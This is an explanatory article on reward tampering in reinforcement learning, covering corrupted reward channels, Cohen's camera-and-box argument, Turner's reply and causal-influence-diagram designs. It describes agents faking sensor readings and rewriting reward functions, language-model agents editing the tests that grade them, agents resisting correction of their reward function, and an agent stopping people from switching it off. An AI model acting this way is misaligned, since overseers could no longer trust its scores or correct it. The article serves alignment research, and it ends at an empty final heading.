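# Reward tampering and judging AI agents by the state of their environment

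## Rewards, observations and the state of the world

Reward tampering is behaviour in which an artificial agent alters the process that produces its reward instead of doing the task the reward was supposed to measure. The reward is the number designers use to train or grade the agent. Designers usually care about the environment state, meaning how the agent's world actually is at a given moment, whether or not anyone observes it, but they can only give the agent a signal about that state. Tampering is possible because this signal passes through cameras, software and people, and the agent may be able to influence any of them.

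*Environmental goals*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, describes a person who wants an agent to put one apricot on a plate. The agent receives video from a camera pointed at the room, and a reward whenever a human observer sees an apricot on the plate and presses a button. As long as the observer presses the button exactly when there is an apricot on the plate, learning to cause button presses is equivalent to learning to put apricots on plates. The two differ if the agent can easily make a fake apricot that fools the observer, take control of the button, change the link between the button and the signal it receives, or take over the incoming channel altogether. The person assumed there was only one effective way to produce the reward, but a more capable agent has several.

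### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Its standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step t, the environment is in a state Sₜ and the agent takes an action Aₜ. The environment then moves to a new state Sₜ₊₁ with a probability given by the transition function T(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ). That probability depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything about the past that affects what happens next. The agent also receives a reward, which is a number, at each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. In the simplest case, the return is the sum of the rewards R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ over an episode of m steps. Many versions use a discount factor slightly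 below 1 to give later rewards less weight.

Sutton and Barto (2018) state the "reward hypothesis" in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard reinforcement learning textbook. The hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of the numbers an agent *receives* as reward.

A toy example makes the pieces concrete. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use a small grid with three rocks, one diamond and a goal area. The agent walks from cell to cell, and pushes a rock or a diamond by walking towards it from an adjacent cell. At each step the reward is

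Rₜ = (number of diamonds in the goal area) − (number of rocks in the goal area).

Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps and the agent pushes the diamond into the goal area at step 8. It then receives a reward of 1 at each step from 8 to 20, for a return of 13. If it also pushes in a rock at step 12, the reward is 0 from then on and the return falls to 4. The best policy moves the diamond to the goal area by the quickest route and leaves the rocks alone, which is what the designers want. The reward can't go wrong in this version because the formula is correct and the agent can't change it or the count that goes into it. Later sections modify the grid so that the agent can change both.

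Most agents do not see the whole grid. An observation is the partial information about the state that reaches the agent, or the reward function, through sensors. The usual model for this is the partially observable MDP. As Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, the environment has a true state s, and after each action the agent receives an observation o with a probability Ω that depends on the new state and the action. The agent keeps a belief state, an internal summary of what its past observations and actions imply about the true state. When the belief state is a probability b(s) for each possible state, the exact update after action a and observation o is

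b′(s′) ∝ Ω(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s).

The agent predicts the state of the world after its action, then gives more weight to the states that make its new observation more likely. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance of an apricot on the plate, and the camera shows an apricot 90% of the time when one is there and 10% of the time when one is not. Seeing an apricot in the camera image raises its belief to 90%. But if the agent knows that it has just taped a photograph of an apricot over the lens, its belief stays at 50%, because the camera would show an apricot whether or not one was on the plate.

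In the standard model, as Wu and colleagues define it, the agent gets only observations, but the reward is, oddly, still a function of the true state, as if whoever computes it could see everything. A reward function that runs on a real computer has no access to the true state. If its only input came from the taped-over camera, it would give a reward for an apricot.

### Intended and observed reward

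The intended reward (or true reward) correctly scores the task that the designers want done. The observed reward is the number that the agent receives, which can differ from the intended reward. The implemented reward function is the program or learned model that computes the observed reward from information about the state.

Standard theory treats the intended and observed rewards as the same. Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent because it defines the task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". For a robot or a program with network access, this separation is an assumption that someone has to enforce. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, call it the secure feedback assumption and argue that it fails whenever the agent and the source of its feedback belong to the same causally connected world. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020),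 in *Specification gaming*, explain that any task specification physically exists somewhere, as a function stored on a computer or as preferences in a person's head, so an agent acting in the world can potentially reach it.

Kumar and colleagues drop the assumption by adding a corruption function to the MDP. This function describes how the true signal is changed before anyone observes it. If the true feedback is D, the agent receives c(S, K, D), where S is the state of the world when the feedback arrives and K is what the agent asked about. The dependence on S matters most because the agent's actions change S. An agent might accidentally enter a state where the feedback is wrong, and a capable agent might do so deliberately.

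The REALab simulator stores the reward as the distance, along one axis, between two blocks in the simulated room. This reward channel is unprotected, so the agent can push the blocks as it can push anything else. Moving one block corrupts the reading until the next value is written. Moving the other also shifts every later reading, because each new value is set relative to that block's original position.

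### Where the signal can be altered

Input tampering means altering the scene in front of the sensors, or the sensors themselves. The reward function still works as written, but it scores a false picture of the state. An agent can stage the scene without touching any equipment. In one experiment that Krakovna and colleagues describe, people judged from camera images whether a simulated robot hand had grasped an object, and the agent learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to have grasped it. As an example of tampering with a sensor, Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

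Reward-function tampering means altering the reward function's code, the place in memory that holds its output, or the feedback used to train it. An agent that can write to the code or the stored output can raise its reward without fooling anyone. Training feedback is involved because designers often cannot write down what they want, so they train a model on human judgements and use its output as the reward. The agent can then influence those judgements. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that gets its user dependent on addictive games, because the resulting preferences are easier to predict and satisfy. The user's higher ratings are sincere, but the user would not have endorsed the change beforehand.

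An outsider can attack at the same points. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) study an adversary who watches every step of training and changes the rewards the learner receives, to make it adopt a policy of the adversary's choosing. They call an environment attackable if the adversary can get its policy followed in nearly every episode while the total size of the changes grows more slowly than the number of episodes. For environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in a set of features, they prove that an attack works if and only if the rewards can be altered so that the adversary's preferred action is the best one, by a positive margin, in every state its policy visits, without changing the rewards for those preferred actions. In some environments this is impossible because the features tie the value of one action to the values of its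 rivals. A successful attack there requires changes whose total size grows in proportion to the length of training, even against a learner with no defences.

This result offers little reassurance about agents that tamper with their own rewards, because it depends on a budget and on an adversary who can only adjust rewards one at a time. An agent that rewrites its reward function once may collect on every later step without tampering again. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists other attacks available to outsiders, which change the agent's actions before they take effect, the way the environment responds, or the observations a trained agent acts on.

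### Hacking and tampering

Reward hacking is the general name for getting a high observed reward without doing the intended task. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) treats tampering as a special case of it, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) divides it into gaming and tampering. A gaming agent exploits a mistake in the reward function without interfering with the reward process. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. The designers had rewarded the wrong thing, although the height was measured accurately.

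Leike and colleagues use the video game Super Mario World as an example of how reward tampering could happen. Players can run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory give itself a higher score, however well the scoring was designed.

The distinction matters in practice because the two problems need different fixes. A better reward function fixes the flipped block by requiring that its top face be above its bottom face, and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. But even a carefully written reward function doesn't help against an agent that can replace it. Leike and colleagues suggest that tampering may call for stronger software and hardware around the reward function, and for protecting the feedback that trains it. They also considered the tampering examples known in 2018 somewhat contrived, but that judgement is out of date now that language-model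 agents edit the tests that grade them.

The boundary between gaming and tampering is less clear than the definitions suggest. Krakovna and colleagues present the hovering robot hand as a case of gaming. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent tampers with the input when it changes the relationship between the features that matter for the task and the input the reward function receives, beyond the range the designers intended. Holding a picture in front of the camera goes beyond that range, while turning one's head does not. The robot hand seems to be tampering by that test, and Everitt and colleagues accept that input tampering is a form of gaming. They also concede that nobody can identify reward-function tampering from a standard MDP alone, because someone first has to specify which part of the environment counts as the reward function and what the agent is supposed to leave alone.

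An older word for much of this is wireheading. The idea goes back to experiments on rats by James Olds and Peter Milner in the 1950s. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the spot where its brain had earlier been electrically stimulated. The experimenters quickly built an apparatus that let the rat trigger the current itself, and it did so energetically and persistently. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014) recounts that rats would cross an electrified grid to reach the lever, and gave up food, water and sleep for it until they died. The word spread through science fiction, including a 1969 novella by Larry Niven.

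Yampolskiy also describes an early case in a machine. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s, could revise its own rules of thumb, and it rated each rule by how often the rule had contributed to something valuable. One rule arose that only searched for highly rated rules and listed itself among the rules that had proposed them, so its own rating became very high. Lenat responded by moving the rating code to where Eurisko could not modify it. Writers have since used "wireheading" for fooled sensors as well as altered reward functions, so the narrower terms are less ambiguous.

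### Two questions

A learner cannot always infer its task from the signal it gets. Suppose that throughout training, the apricot on the plate, the picture of an apricot and the button press always occurred together. The rewards then fit "put an apricot on the plate" and "make the button go down" equally well, and more data of the same sort will not distinguish between them. A theorem on corrupted rewards, in the next section, makes this precise.

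An observer also may not be able to infer the agent's goal from its score. Kumar and colleagues point out that reward is used both to train the agent and to evaluate it, and that standard models use the same number for both. In their simulator, the designers compute the evaluation separately from the underlying simulation, where pushing blocks cannot affect it. Outside a simulator, the observer may have only the record of button presses that the agent was learning from. An agent seeking apricots and an agent seeking button presses would produce the same record, at least until an easier way to press the button became available.

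## Why a corruptible reward signal is weak evidence of the goal

Suppose a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits and gives the maximum reward whenever the robot stands in the shower. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to study what an agent can learn about its task when some of its rewards may be wrong. The robot may well consider the possibility of a fault, but the sensor is its only source of information about which activities are good, and gives the same high reading every time the robot stands in the shower.

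### A model of corrupt rewards

Their model, the corrupt reward Markov decision process, is an ordinary MDP with rewards between 0 and 1, a true reward function Ṙ and a corruption function C, which is simpler than the one that Kumar and colleagues later used. A dot marks the true reward and a hat marks the observed one. In state s the agent receives

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

C_s leaves the reward unchanged where the sensor works, but in the shower it turns every reward into 1. The definition doesn't depend on what causes the corruption, so it covers gaming as well as tampering. In one example, an agent learned to play a boat-racing game by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. In another, an agent has hijacked its reward channel. Both agents have reached states where the observed reward is high and the true reward is low.

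Corruption is a harder problem than noise. If a sensor reads too high as often as it reads too low, the average of many readings comes close to the right value, so most reinforcement learning methods can cope with the noise. The shower sensor is wrong in the same direction every time, so averaging more readings doesn't correct the error.

Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is the true reward that the best policy would have collected over t steps minus the true reward that the agent's policy collects on average. The best policy is chosen with full knowledge of the world, including where the reward is corrupted. If the robot spends 100 steps in the shower when it could have been baking cakes for a true reward of 0.8 a step, its observed reward totals a perfect 100, but its true reward totals 0, so its regret is 80.

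### Two worlds that look the same

The agent doesn't know which world it is in, so Everitt and colleagues look at its regret in the possible world where it does worst. Their No Free Lunch theorem applies when the agent can't rule out any true reward function or corruption function. Every policy's worst-case regret is then at least half that of the worst possible policy.

A house with two rooms is enough to see why. The robot reads a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.8 in the kitchen, where it bakes cakes. At least two worlds fit these readings:

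| World | Shower, true | Shower, observed | Kitchen, true | Kitchen, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shower sensor is faulty | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Kitchen sensor is faulty | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In the second world, the designers do want the robot to stand in the shower, and the kitchen sensor overstates the value of cakes. Suppose the robot can switch rooms instantly and spends a share p of 100 steps in the shower. Because it sees the same readings in both worlds, p is the same in both. If the shower sensor is faulty, the robot collects 80(1 − p) out of a possible 80, for a regret of 80p. If the kitchen sensor is faulty, it collects 100p + 20(1 − p) out of a possible 100, for a regret of 80(1 − p). The two regrets always add up to 80, so whatever the robot does, its regret is at least 40 in one of the worlds.

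The general proof builds such a mirror image for every world. Given a true reward function Ṙ and a corruption function C, define

Ṙ⁻(s) = 1 − Ṙ(s) and C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x).

Good states become bad and bad states become good, but the corruption undoes the change before the agent sees it:

C⁻_s(Ṙ⁻(s)) = C_s(1 − (1 − Ṙ(s))) = C_s(Ṙ(s)) = R̂(s).

A policy chooses its actions on the basis of what it has observed, so it behaves identically in both worlds. At each step the two true rewards add up to 1, and over t steps the two totals G and G⁻ add up to t. Let M be the highest total that any policy can get in the original world and m the lowest. The highest total in the mirror world is then t − m, and the two regrets add up to

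(M − G) + (t − m − G⁻) = M − m.

At least one of the regrets must be (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is the regret of the worst policy in the original world, so picking the world where this difference is largest proves the theorem.

In the two-room house, the true rewards for staying in one room or the other can differ by at most 100 over 100 steps, when one room is worth 1 per step and the other 0. So no robot can guarantee a regret below 50. A robot that ignores its rewards and spends half its time in each room guarantees a regret of at most 50. If nothing is known about the corruption, then, using the reward signal can't improve on that guarantee.

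### Treating reward as evidence

Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, because if every kind of corruption is possible, nothing connects the observed rewards to the true ones. Designers usually know more about the possible corruption, so the next step is to see whether reasonable assumptions help the agent do better.

They assume that designers have made certain states safe, such as those where the robot is back in the lab, and that at most q of the remaining, "risky" states are corrupt. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other and can stay in any state. Finally, they assume that high rewards are common, meaning that for any number δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ. None of their examples satisfies the seemingly simpler assumption that observed rewards are always close to true ones. In the shower,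 for instance, the observed reward is 1 and the true reward is 0, which is the largest possible difference.

Even with a tight limit on corruption, an agent may be able to rule out few reward functions. Suppose there are two states, the only possible rewards are 0 and 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. If it observes 0 in one state and 1 in the other, it can rule out only that both readings are reversed, so three of the four possible reward functions remain.

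Everitt and colleagues then compare two idealised agents. Each has a prior, meaning a probability for every world it might be in, and updates it as observations come in. The RL agent maximises the observed reward it expects to get. The CR agent maximises the *true* reward it expects to get, and uses observed reward only as evidence about that. If it learned that the shower reading was probably false, it would stay out of the shower. One would expect it to do much better than the RL agent, but they prove that there are classes of worlds, satisfying all of these assumptions, in which both agents have a long-run regret of

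1 − 1/n per step,

where n is the number of risky states. Two corrupt states are enough to produce this result.

The CR agent visits ten rooms whose sensors read 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, then settles in the room it believes has the highest expected true reward. Suppose it chooses the room that reads 1. The readings fit a world where every sensor works, but they fit equally well a world where that room is truly worth 0.1, the room that reads 0.1 is truly worth 1, and the other eight sensors are correct. In the second world, the agent gets a true reward of 0.1 per step forever when it could have had 1, so its regret is 0.9 per step.

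A more suspicious agent does no better. If its prior leads it to distrust the highest reading and settle in the room that reads 0.6, there is another world where that room is worth 0.1 and the room with the lowest reading is worth 1. With a hundred rooms, the regret rises to 0.99. The theorem requires that, once the agent has seen everything, its prior strictly favours one state over the others, but almost all priors meet this condition.

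As with the apricot photograph taped over the lens, observations that are equally likely in both worlds can't change the agent's relative confidence in them. Suppose the robot knows that the kitchen's true reward is 0.8 and starts with a 90% probability that the shower sensor works. A shower is worth 1 if the sensor works and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected true reward is 0.9, and the robot stands in the shower. After a million showers the probability is still 90%, because the robot's observations are equally likely whether or not the sensor works. A robot that started at 70% would expect only 0.7 from a shower, so it would bake cakes instead, and it would never change its mind either. Neither robot is trying to exploit a broken sensor. They act differently because their designers gave them different starting probabilities.

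This worst-case result doesn't imply that agents like this usually fail. If the designers choose a good prior, the CR agent can do very well. But the prior must already contain the information the agent needs, because the agent can't get it from the rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no other evidence to check an inflated reading against. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which would let the robot learn about the shower while standing in the kitchen, and quantilisation, which picks at random among highly rewarded states.

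Replacing rewards with another kind of evidence doesn't necessarily help. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an agent works out what a person wants by watching what the person does. Some safety researchers argued informally that such an agent would be immune to corruption, because it has no interest in spoiling its own evidence. Everitt and colleagues constructed a counterexample with two rooms. Whenever the agent is in the second room and leaves the choice to the person, it sees the person try to stay, but half the time they end up in the first room anyway. The person may want to stay and succeed only half the time, or may want to leave and succeed half the time, while the agent misperceives what people do in that room. Both explanations predict the same observations, so an agent that considers misperception less likely will stay in the second room for good, which is the worst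 possible outcome if the person wanted to leave. This example is much more contrived than the shower example, so these agents may be less vulnerable in practice.

### The box and the camera

The agents above have no experiment that could tell the two worlds apart. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent that could devise one, and argue that the result would push it towards tampering.

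Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is, so that we can set aside the problem of measuring what we want. A camera films the display, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Two hypotheses explain all the rewards the agent has received so far. On the "distal" hypothesis, the reward equals the number on the box. On the "proximal" hypothesis, it equals the number in the camera's image. The designers want the agent to act on the distal hypothesis, but past data can't favour either one as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera.

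The agent can test the hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Cohen and Hutter explain in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for The Conversation, that the agent will then receive the number on the paper. That refutes the distal hypothesis, and the agent starts maximising what the camera sees. No experiment could give the opposite result, because the agent learns the result of every experiment through the camera. Cohen and colleagues describe the agent as unable to tell the message from what the message refers to.

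An agent like the CR agent could keep the box as its goal and treat the reading from the paper as corrupt, but then the paper test would no longer distinguish between the hypotheses. Both would predict the same reading, so the agent would have to rely on its prior again.

Whether the test is worth running depends on how much the agent stands to gain. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, so controlling the camera would add 0.4 to every reward. If the agent gives the proximal hypothesis a probability p and cares about the next T rewards, it can expect to gain about 0.4 × p × T from testing it. If p is 10% and T is 1,000, the expected gain is 40, which would justify giving up quite a lot of reward to run the test. If p is one in a billion and T is 5, the expected gain is practically zero.

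In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen goes through the assumptions behind the argument:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so runs a test when the information is worth the cost.
3. It doesn't begin with an overwhelming bias towards the distal hypothesis.
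4. Testing is cheap.
5. The agent has a wide enough range of actions that some plan would let it take over the world.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat weaker opponents in a contest that it is possible to win.

The case for tampering uses only the first four. The other two lead to a much more drastic conclusion, that the agent would leave people with too little energy to survive. Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent can always make it slightly more likely that the camera will keep seeing a 1, by guarding it against asteroids, cosmic rays or people who might interfere. Each improvement takes energy, and the agent never has a reason to stop making them.

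### Objections and replies

One objection is that the designers could tell the agent that the box is what matters. Cohen replies that a sentence is not a procedure for choosing actions. He has seen no convincing proposal for turning a sentence into such a procedure, although he doesn't think it is impossible. This reply is weaker now that language models routinely follow written instructions. But developers train those models partly with rewards, so one can still ask what they learned from the rewards.

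The designers could also hold up the paper during training and press a button to signal that the resulting reward doesn't count. The proximal hypothesis still fits with a small amendment, that the reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone is pressing the button. Cohen grants that enough such complications might make the hypothesis too complicated for the agent to ever consider, and would like to see research on whether that could work.

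He also accepts that the argument doesn't apply to every agent. For a chess program, "I get a reward for winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a planet with a computer on it that decides who has won, so the program has no reason to waste moves on testing the second hypothesis. The proximal hypothesis adds little complexity for an agent that already needs a detailed understanding of cameras and computers to do its job. Agents that care only about the near future are also safer, because a test takes up more of the time that matters to them. But the time limit has to be secure, since an agent that maximises its reward over the next hour might gain from breaking the clock that ends the hour.

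Cohen's interviewers asked why an agent would take over the world when it could overwrite the part of its memory that holds the reward. Cohen answered that people would notice and switch it off, so an agent with long-term plans would also have to stop them. The interviewers also asked whether several equally capable agents might keep one another in check. Cohen expects them to cooperate because, for example, a defence against comets would protect all of their rewards. Both answers depend on the assumption that the agents want reward over the long run.

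Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward shapes an agent, but the agent need not want it. The argument covers methods that train a network by making actions more likely when reward follows them, without giving it an explicit model of its environment. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The training strengthens whatever led the robot to do that, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later works out that it could press the button itself, it has no particular reason to, because nothing in its training has strengthened thoughts about the button. It even has a reason not to, since pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and less rubbish would then end up in the bin.

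Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for seeking reward, reaching the goal and finding red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people mostly pursue other things. Turner concedes that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a maximiser of expected reward, would seize control of its reward, but doubts that trained systems come to resemble it. Turner also advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict the effects of pressing it, effectively admitting that an early accident could teach the wrong lesson.

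In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen answers with the example of an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it must work out what counts as success in each new game, so it has to treat something it observes, such as the score on the screen, as information about its goal. The agent can interfere with whatever it observes. Cohen also finds it hard to believe that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to. Evolution, Cohen argues, is slow and works only from what has already happened. It has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world could prepare an agent for situations that have never occurred.

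The disagreement is largely about what kind of agent training produces. Turner's argument is most convincing for an agent that has learned a fixed set of habits, and Cohen's for one that must keep working out what it is supposed to do. The training method doesn't determine which kind you get, because even a method that uses no model of the environment can produce a network that learns and plans internally. On either view, a high score is poor evidence of what the agent is pursuing. If Turner is right, the score is equally consistent with an agent that pursues the intended goal, the red object or the reward. If Cohen is right, an agent about to tamper with the camera will have an excellent record.

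Exploiting loopholes in a task also doesn't show that a language model's goal is reward. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner says he drafted a partial retraction of the earlier essay because of such behaviour, but decided against it because the essay had never been about loopholes. A model may exploit them because similar shortcuts worked in training, without caring about reward as such. Cases where the grader's preferences conflict with someone else's provide better evidence. OpenAI has created such conflicts by training a model on invented documents that describe graders rewarding one way of writing code while the model's users or developers prefer another.

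## Altering the reward function

Designers can try to protect a reward function by isolating or encrypting the program that computes it. Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most such defences. They instead look for designs that give the agent no incentive to alter its reward function, and they check each design with a causal influence diagram.

### Causal influence diagrams

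A causal influence diagram is a graph whose arrows never form a loop. Squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are utilities (the numbers whose expected sum the agent maximises), and circles are everything else, such as environment states. A solid arrow from one node to another means the first can directly affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision comes from something the agent knows when it decides.

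In the diagram of an ordinary MDP, the action A₁ has an arrow to the next state S₂. S₂ has arrows to the reward R₂ and the following state S₃, and S₃ has an arrow to R₃. A dotted arrow from S₁ to A₁ shows that the agent sees the state before it acts.

An agent has an instrumental goal to influence a variable X only if it can change X and changing X can raise its reward. In the diagram, this requires a path of arrows from a decision through X to a utility.

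*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves this for diagrams with one decision. Suppose X took the value it would have had if the agent had chosen d, while the agent's actual decision stayed the same. The agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on X if, under every optimal policy, this substitution would change the expected utility for some d. Without a path from the decision to the utility through X, either the decision can't affect X or X can't affect the utility, so the substitution changes nothing and there is no incentive.

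One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and gets a reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may have a reason to make those opinions more extreme if that makes clicks easier to get. The designers can remove this incentive by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's *original* opinions. The system still has a reason to choose posts the user likes, but changing the user's opinions no longer increases its reward.

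A diagram can rule out an instrumental goal, but it can't prove that one exists. An arrow only means that one variable can depend on another, and the actual function may not use that input. For instance, an agent whose reward function already gives every state the highest possible reward has nothing to gain from changing it, although the diagram has a path through the reward function. The theorem guarantees only that at least one set of functions compatible with the diagram would create the incentive. Diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is. If designers overlook a real causal link, they may rule out an incentive that the agent has.

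When every path from X to a utility passes through one of the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only possible reason to influence X is to make X more informative about something else. In an example from *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), the agent has a reason to influence a person's physical activity for its own sake, but would interfere with the step count or the fitness tracker's firmware only to get better information.

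*MONA* (2025) uses the path rule to compare ordinary reinforcement learning with its own method, which optimises each action only for its immediate reward and an approval score. An ordinary agent can have an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent's incentives can extend only to the state its action leads to and that step's reward and approval score.

### A grid with a reward function that can change

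To study reward-function tampering, Everitt and colleagues add the reward function to the diagram as a variable. The agent's observed reward at time t is R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Θₜ is the implemented reward function. The intended reward is R(Sₜ; Θ\*), where Θ\* never changes. The next implemented reward function depends on the current one, the intended one, the state and the agent's action, so it can change because the user corrects it or the agent interferes with it.

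The rocks-and-diamonds grid now has two numbers that the agent can alter:

Rₜ = Θ_diamond,ₜ · (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock,ₜ · (rocks in the goal area).

Each number has its own tile, and switches between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on that tile. The grid also has a user tile. When the agent visits it, the user sets the numbers to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The designers made a mistake at the start, so the initial reward function gives +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. They are relying on the agent to visit the user tile and stay off the two number tiles.

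| In the goal area | Initial reward | After the user's correction | Both numbers at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diamond | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| One rock | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| One of each | 0 | 0 | +2 |

A standard agent maximises the rewards it will actually receive, so its best policy is to set both numbers to +1 and then collect both diamonds and rocks. The agent needs to visit the diamond tile only once if it avoids the user. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, its observed reward is 2 per step and its intended reward is 0.

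In the diagram, the designers want the agent to use the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂, on which it earns reward by moving objects. The path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ makes tampering a possible instrumental goal.

### Planning with the current reward function

One remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by the reward function it has now. At step k, a standard agent chooses actions to maximise the expected value of

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ).

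Under current-reward-function optimisation, it maximises the expected value of

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ).

Only the index on Θ has changed. A different Θₖ might give the agent more reward, but Θₖ was set before the agent acted, so none of its actions can change Θₖ. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines, programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

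*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. The agent discovers that a bug also lets it type a command that makes its utility function always return 1. If it scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment, it should type the command. If it uses its current function and foresees that typing the command would make it stop trying to win, it should leave the bug alone.

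But an agent that adopts a new objective whenever its reward function changes may undo its own work. It might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues distinguish between agents that take such reversals into account when they plan and agents that ignore them.

Suppose an episode in the grid lasts 20 steps. The agent can have an object in the goal area from step 6 if it takes the short route past the user, or from step 9 if it goes around the user. The agent starts with the mistaken reward function, which gives reward for rocks.

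An agent that foresees changes to its reward function predicts that, on the short route, the user will correct the function and the agent will then deliver a diamond. Under its current function, a diamond in place from step 6 to step 20 is worth −15, while going around the user and delivering a rock is worth 12. So the agent avoids the user, stays off the number tiles and gathers rocks. In the diagram, this behavior comes from the path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, on which the agent protects its reward function to control its own later actions. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would protect their goals for this reason.

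An agent that ignores changes to its reward function plans as though it would keep its current function throughout. It expects a rock to be worth 15 by the short route and 12 by the long one, so it takes the short route. When it reaches the user, the function changes, and from the next step on it plans for diamonds. It doesn't visit the number tiles, because the detour would take time and it assumes the tiles wouldn't change its function.

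This agent does what the designers want, but partly because of the layout. It has no reason to avoid the user or look for them. If the short route had bypassed the user, the agent would have gathered rocks. If the route had crossed a number tile, the agent would have switched that number by accident.

The 2016 analysis recommended the opposite. It concluded that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function, which is the design that gathers rocks in the grid. The earlier paper dealt with agents that might lose a goal worth keeping, whereas the agent in the grid starts with a goal that needs correcting. Designers therefore have to decide whether they are more worried about accidental damage to a good reward function or about an agent that resists correction of a bad one.

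The agent that ignores changes to its reward function is also simpler to program. For each policy, it simulates the future states, adds up their rewards under the current reward function, and picks the policy with the highest total. An agent that foresees changes has to work backwards from the last step. It works out what it would do then under each possible reward function, uses the answer to plan the step before, and so on. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that updates its estimates as though the agent will take the best available action next, may naturally ignore changes. They suggest that some versions of SARSA, which uses the action the agent actually takes next, may take them into account.

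### Three assumptions

The results hold only if the diagram lacks certain arrows, and Everitt and colleagues state these conditions as three assumptions.

The reward function must be *private*, meaning that it can't directly affect the environment state. It isn't private if others can read it and respond to it. An agent might then rewrite its function to convince them that it is inclined to cooperate, and it could gain from this even if it judges the outcome by its current function.

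It must also be *uninformative* about transitions. Once the agent knows the current state and its action, the reward functions it has had so far must tell it nothing more about what happens next:

P(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ, Θ₁, …, Θₜ) = P(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ).

An agent that foresees changes to its reward function might alter it as an experiment, because the user's reaction could reveal something useful. An agent that ignores such changes doesn't have this motive, because it plans as though it will never observe its later reward functions.

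Finally, the reward function must be *state-based*. When the agent uses its current function to score a future moment, the score must depend on the state at that moment and not on the reward function in place by then. Suppose the current function gave an extra point whenever the stored number for rocks was +1. The agent would then have a reason to set that number to +1 and keep it there, even though it was planning with its current function.

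If all three assumptions hold, the only instrumental goal that an agent that foresees changes can have for its reward function is to preserve it. For an agent that ignores changes, a private, state-based reward function is enough to rule out any such goal. Everitt and colleagues accept that many real settings won't fully meet these conditions. Privacy looks especially doubtful for a deployed system, because its developers are likely to inspect the reward function and act on what they find.

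### Trying it in trained agents

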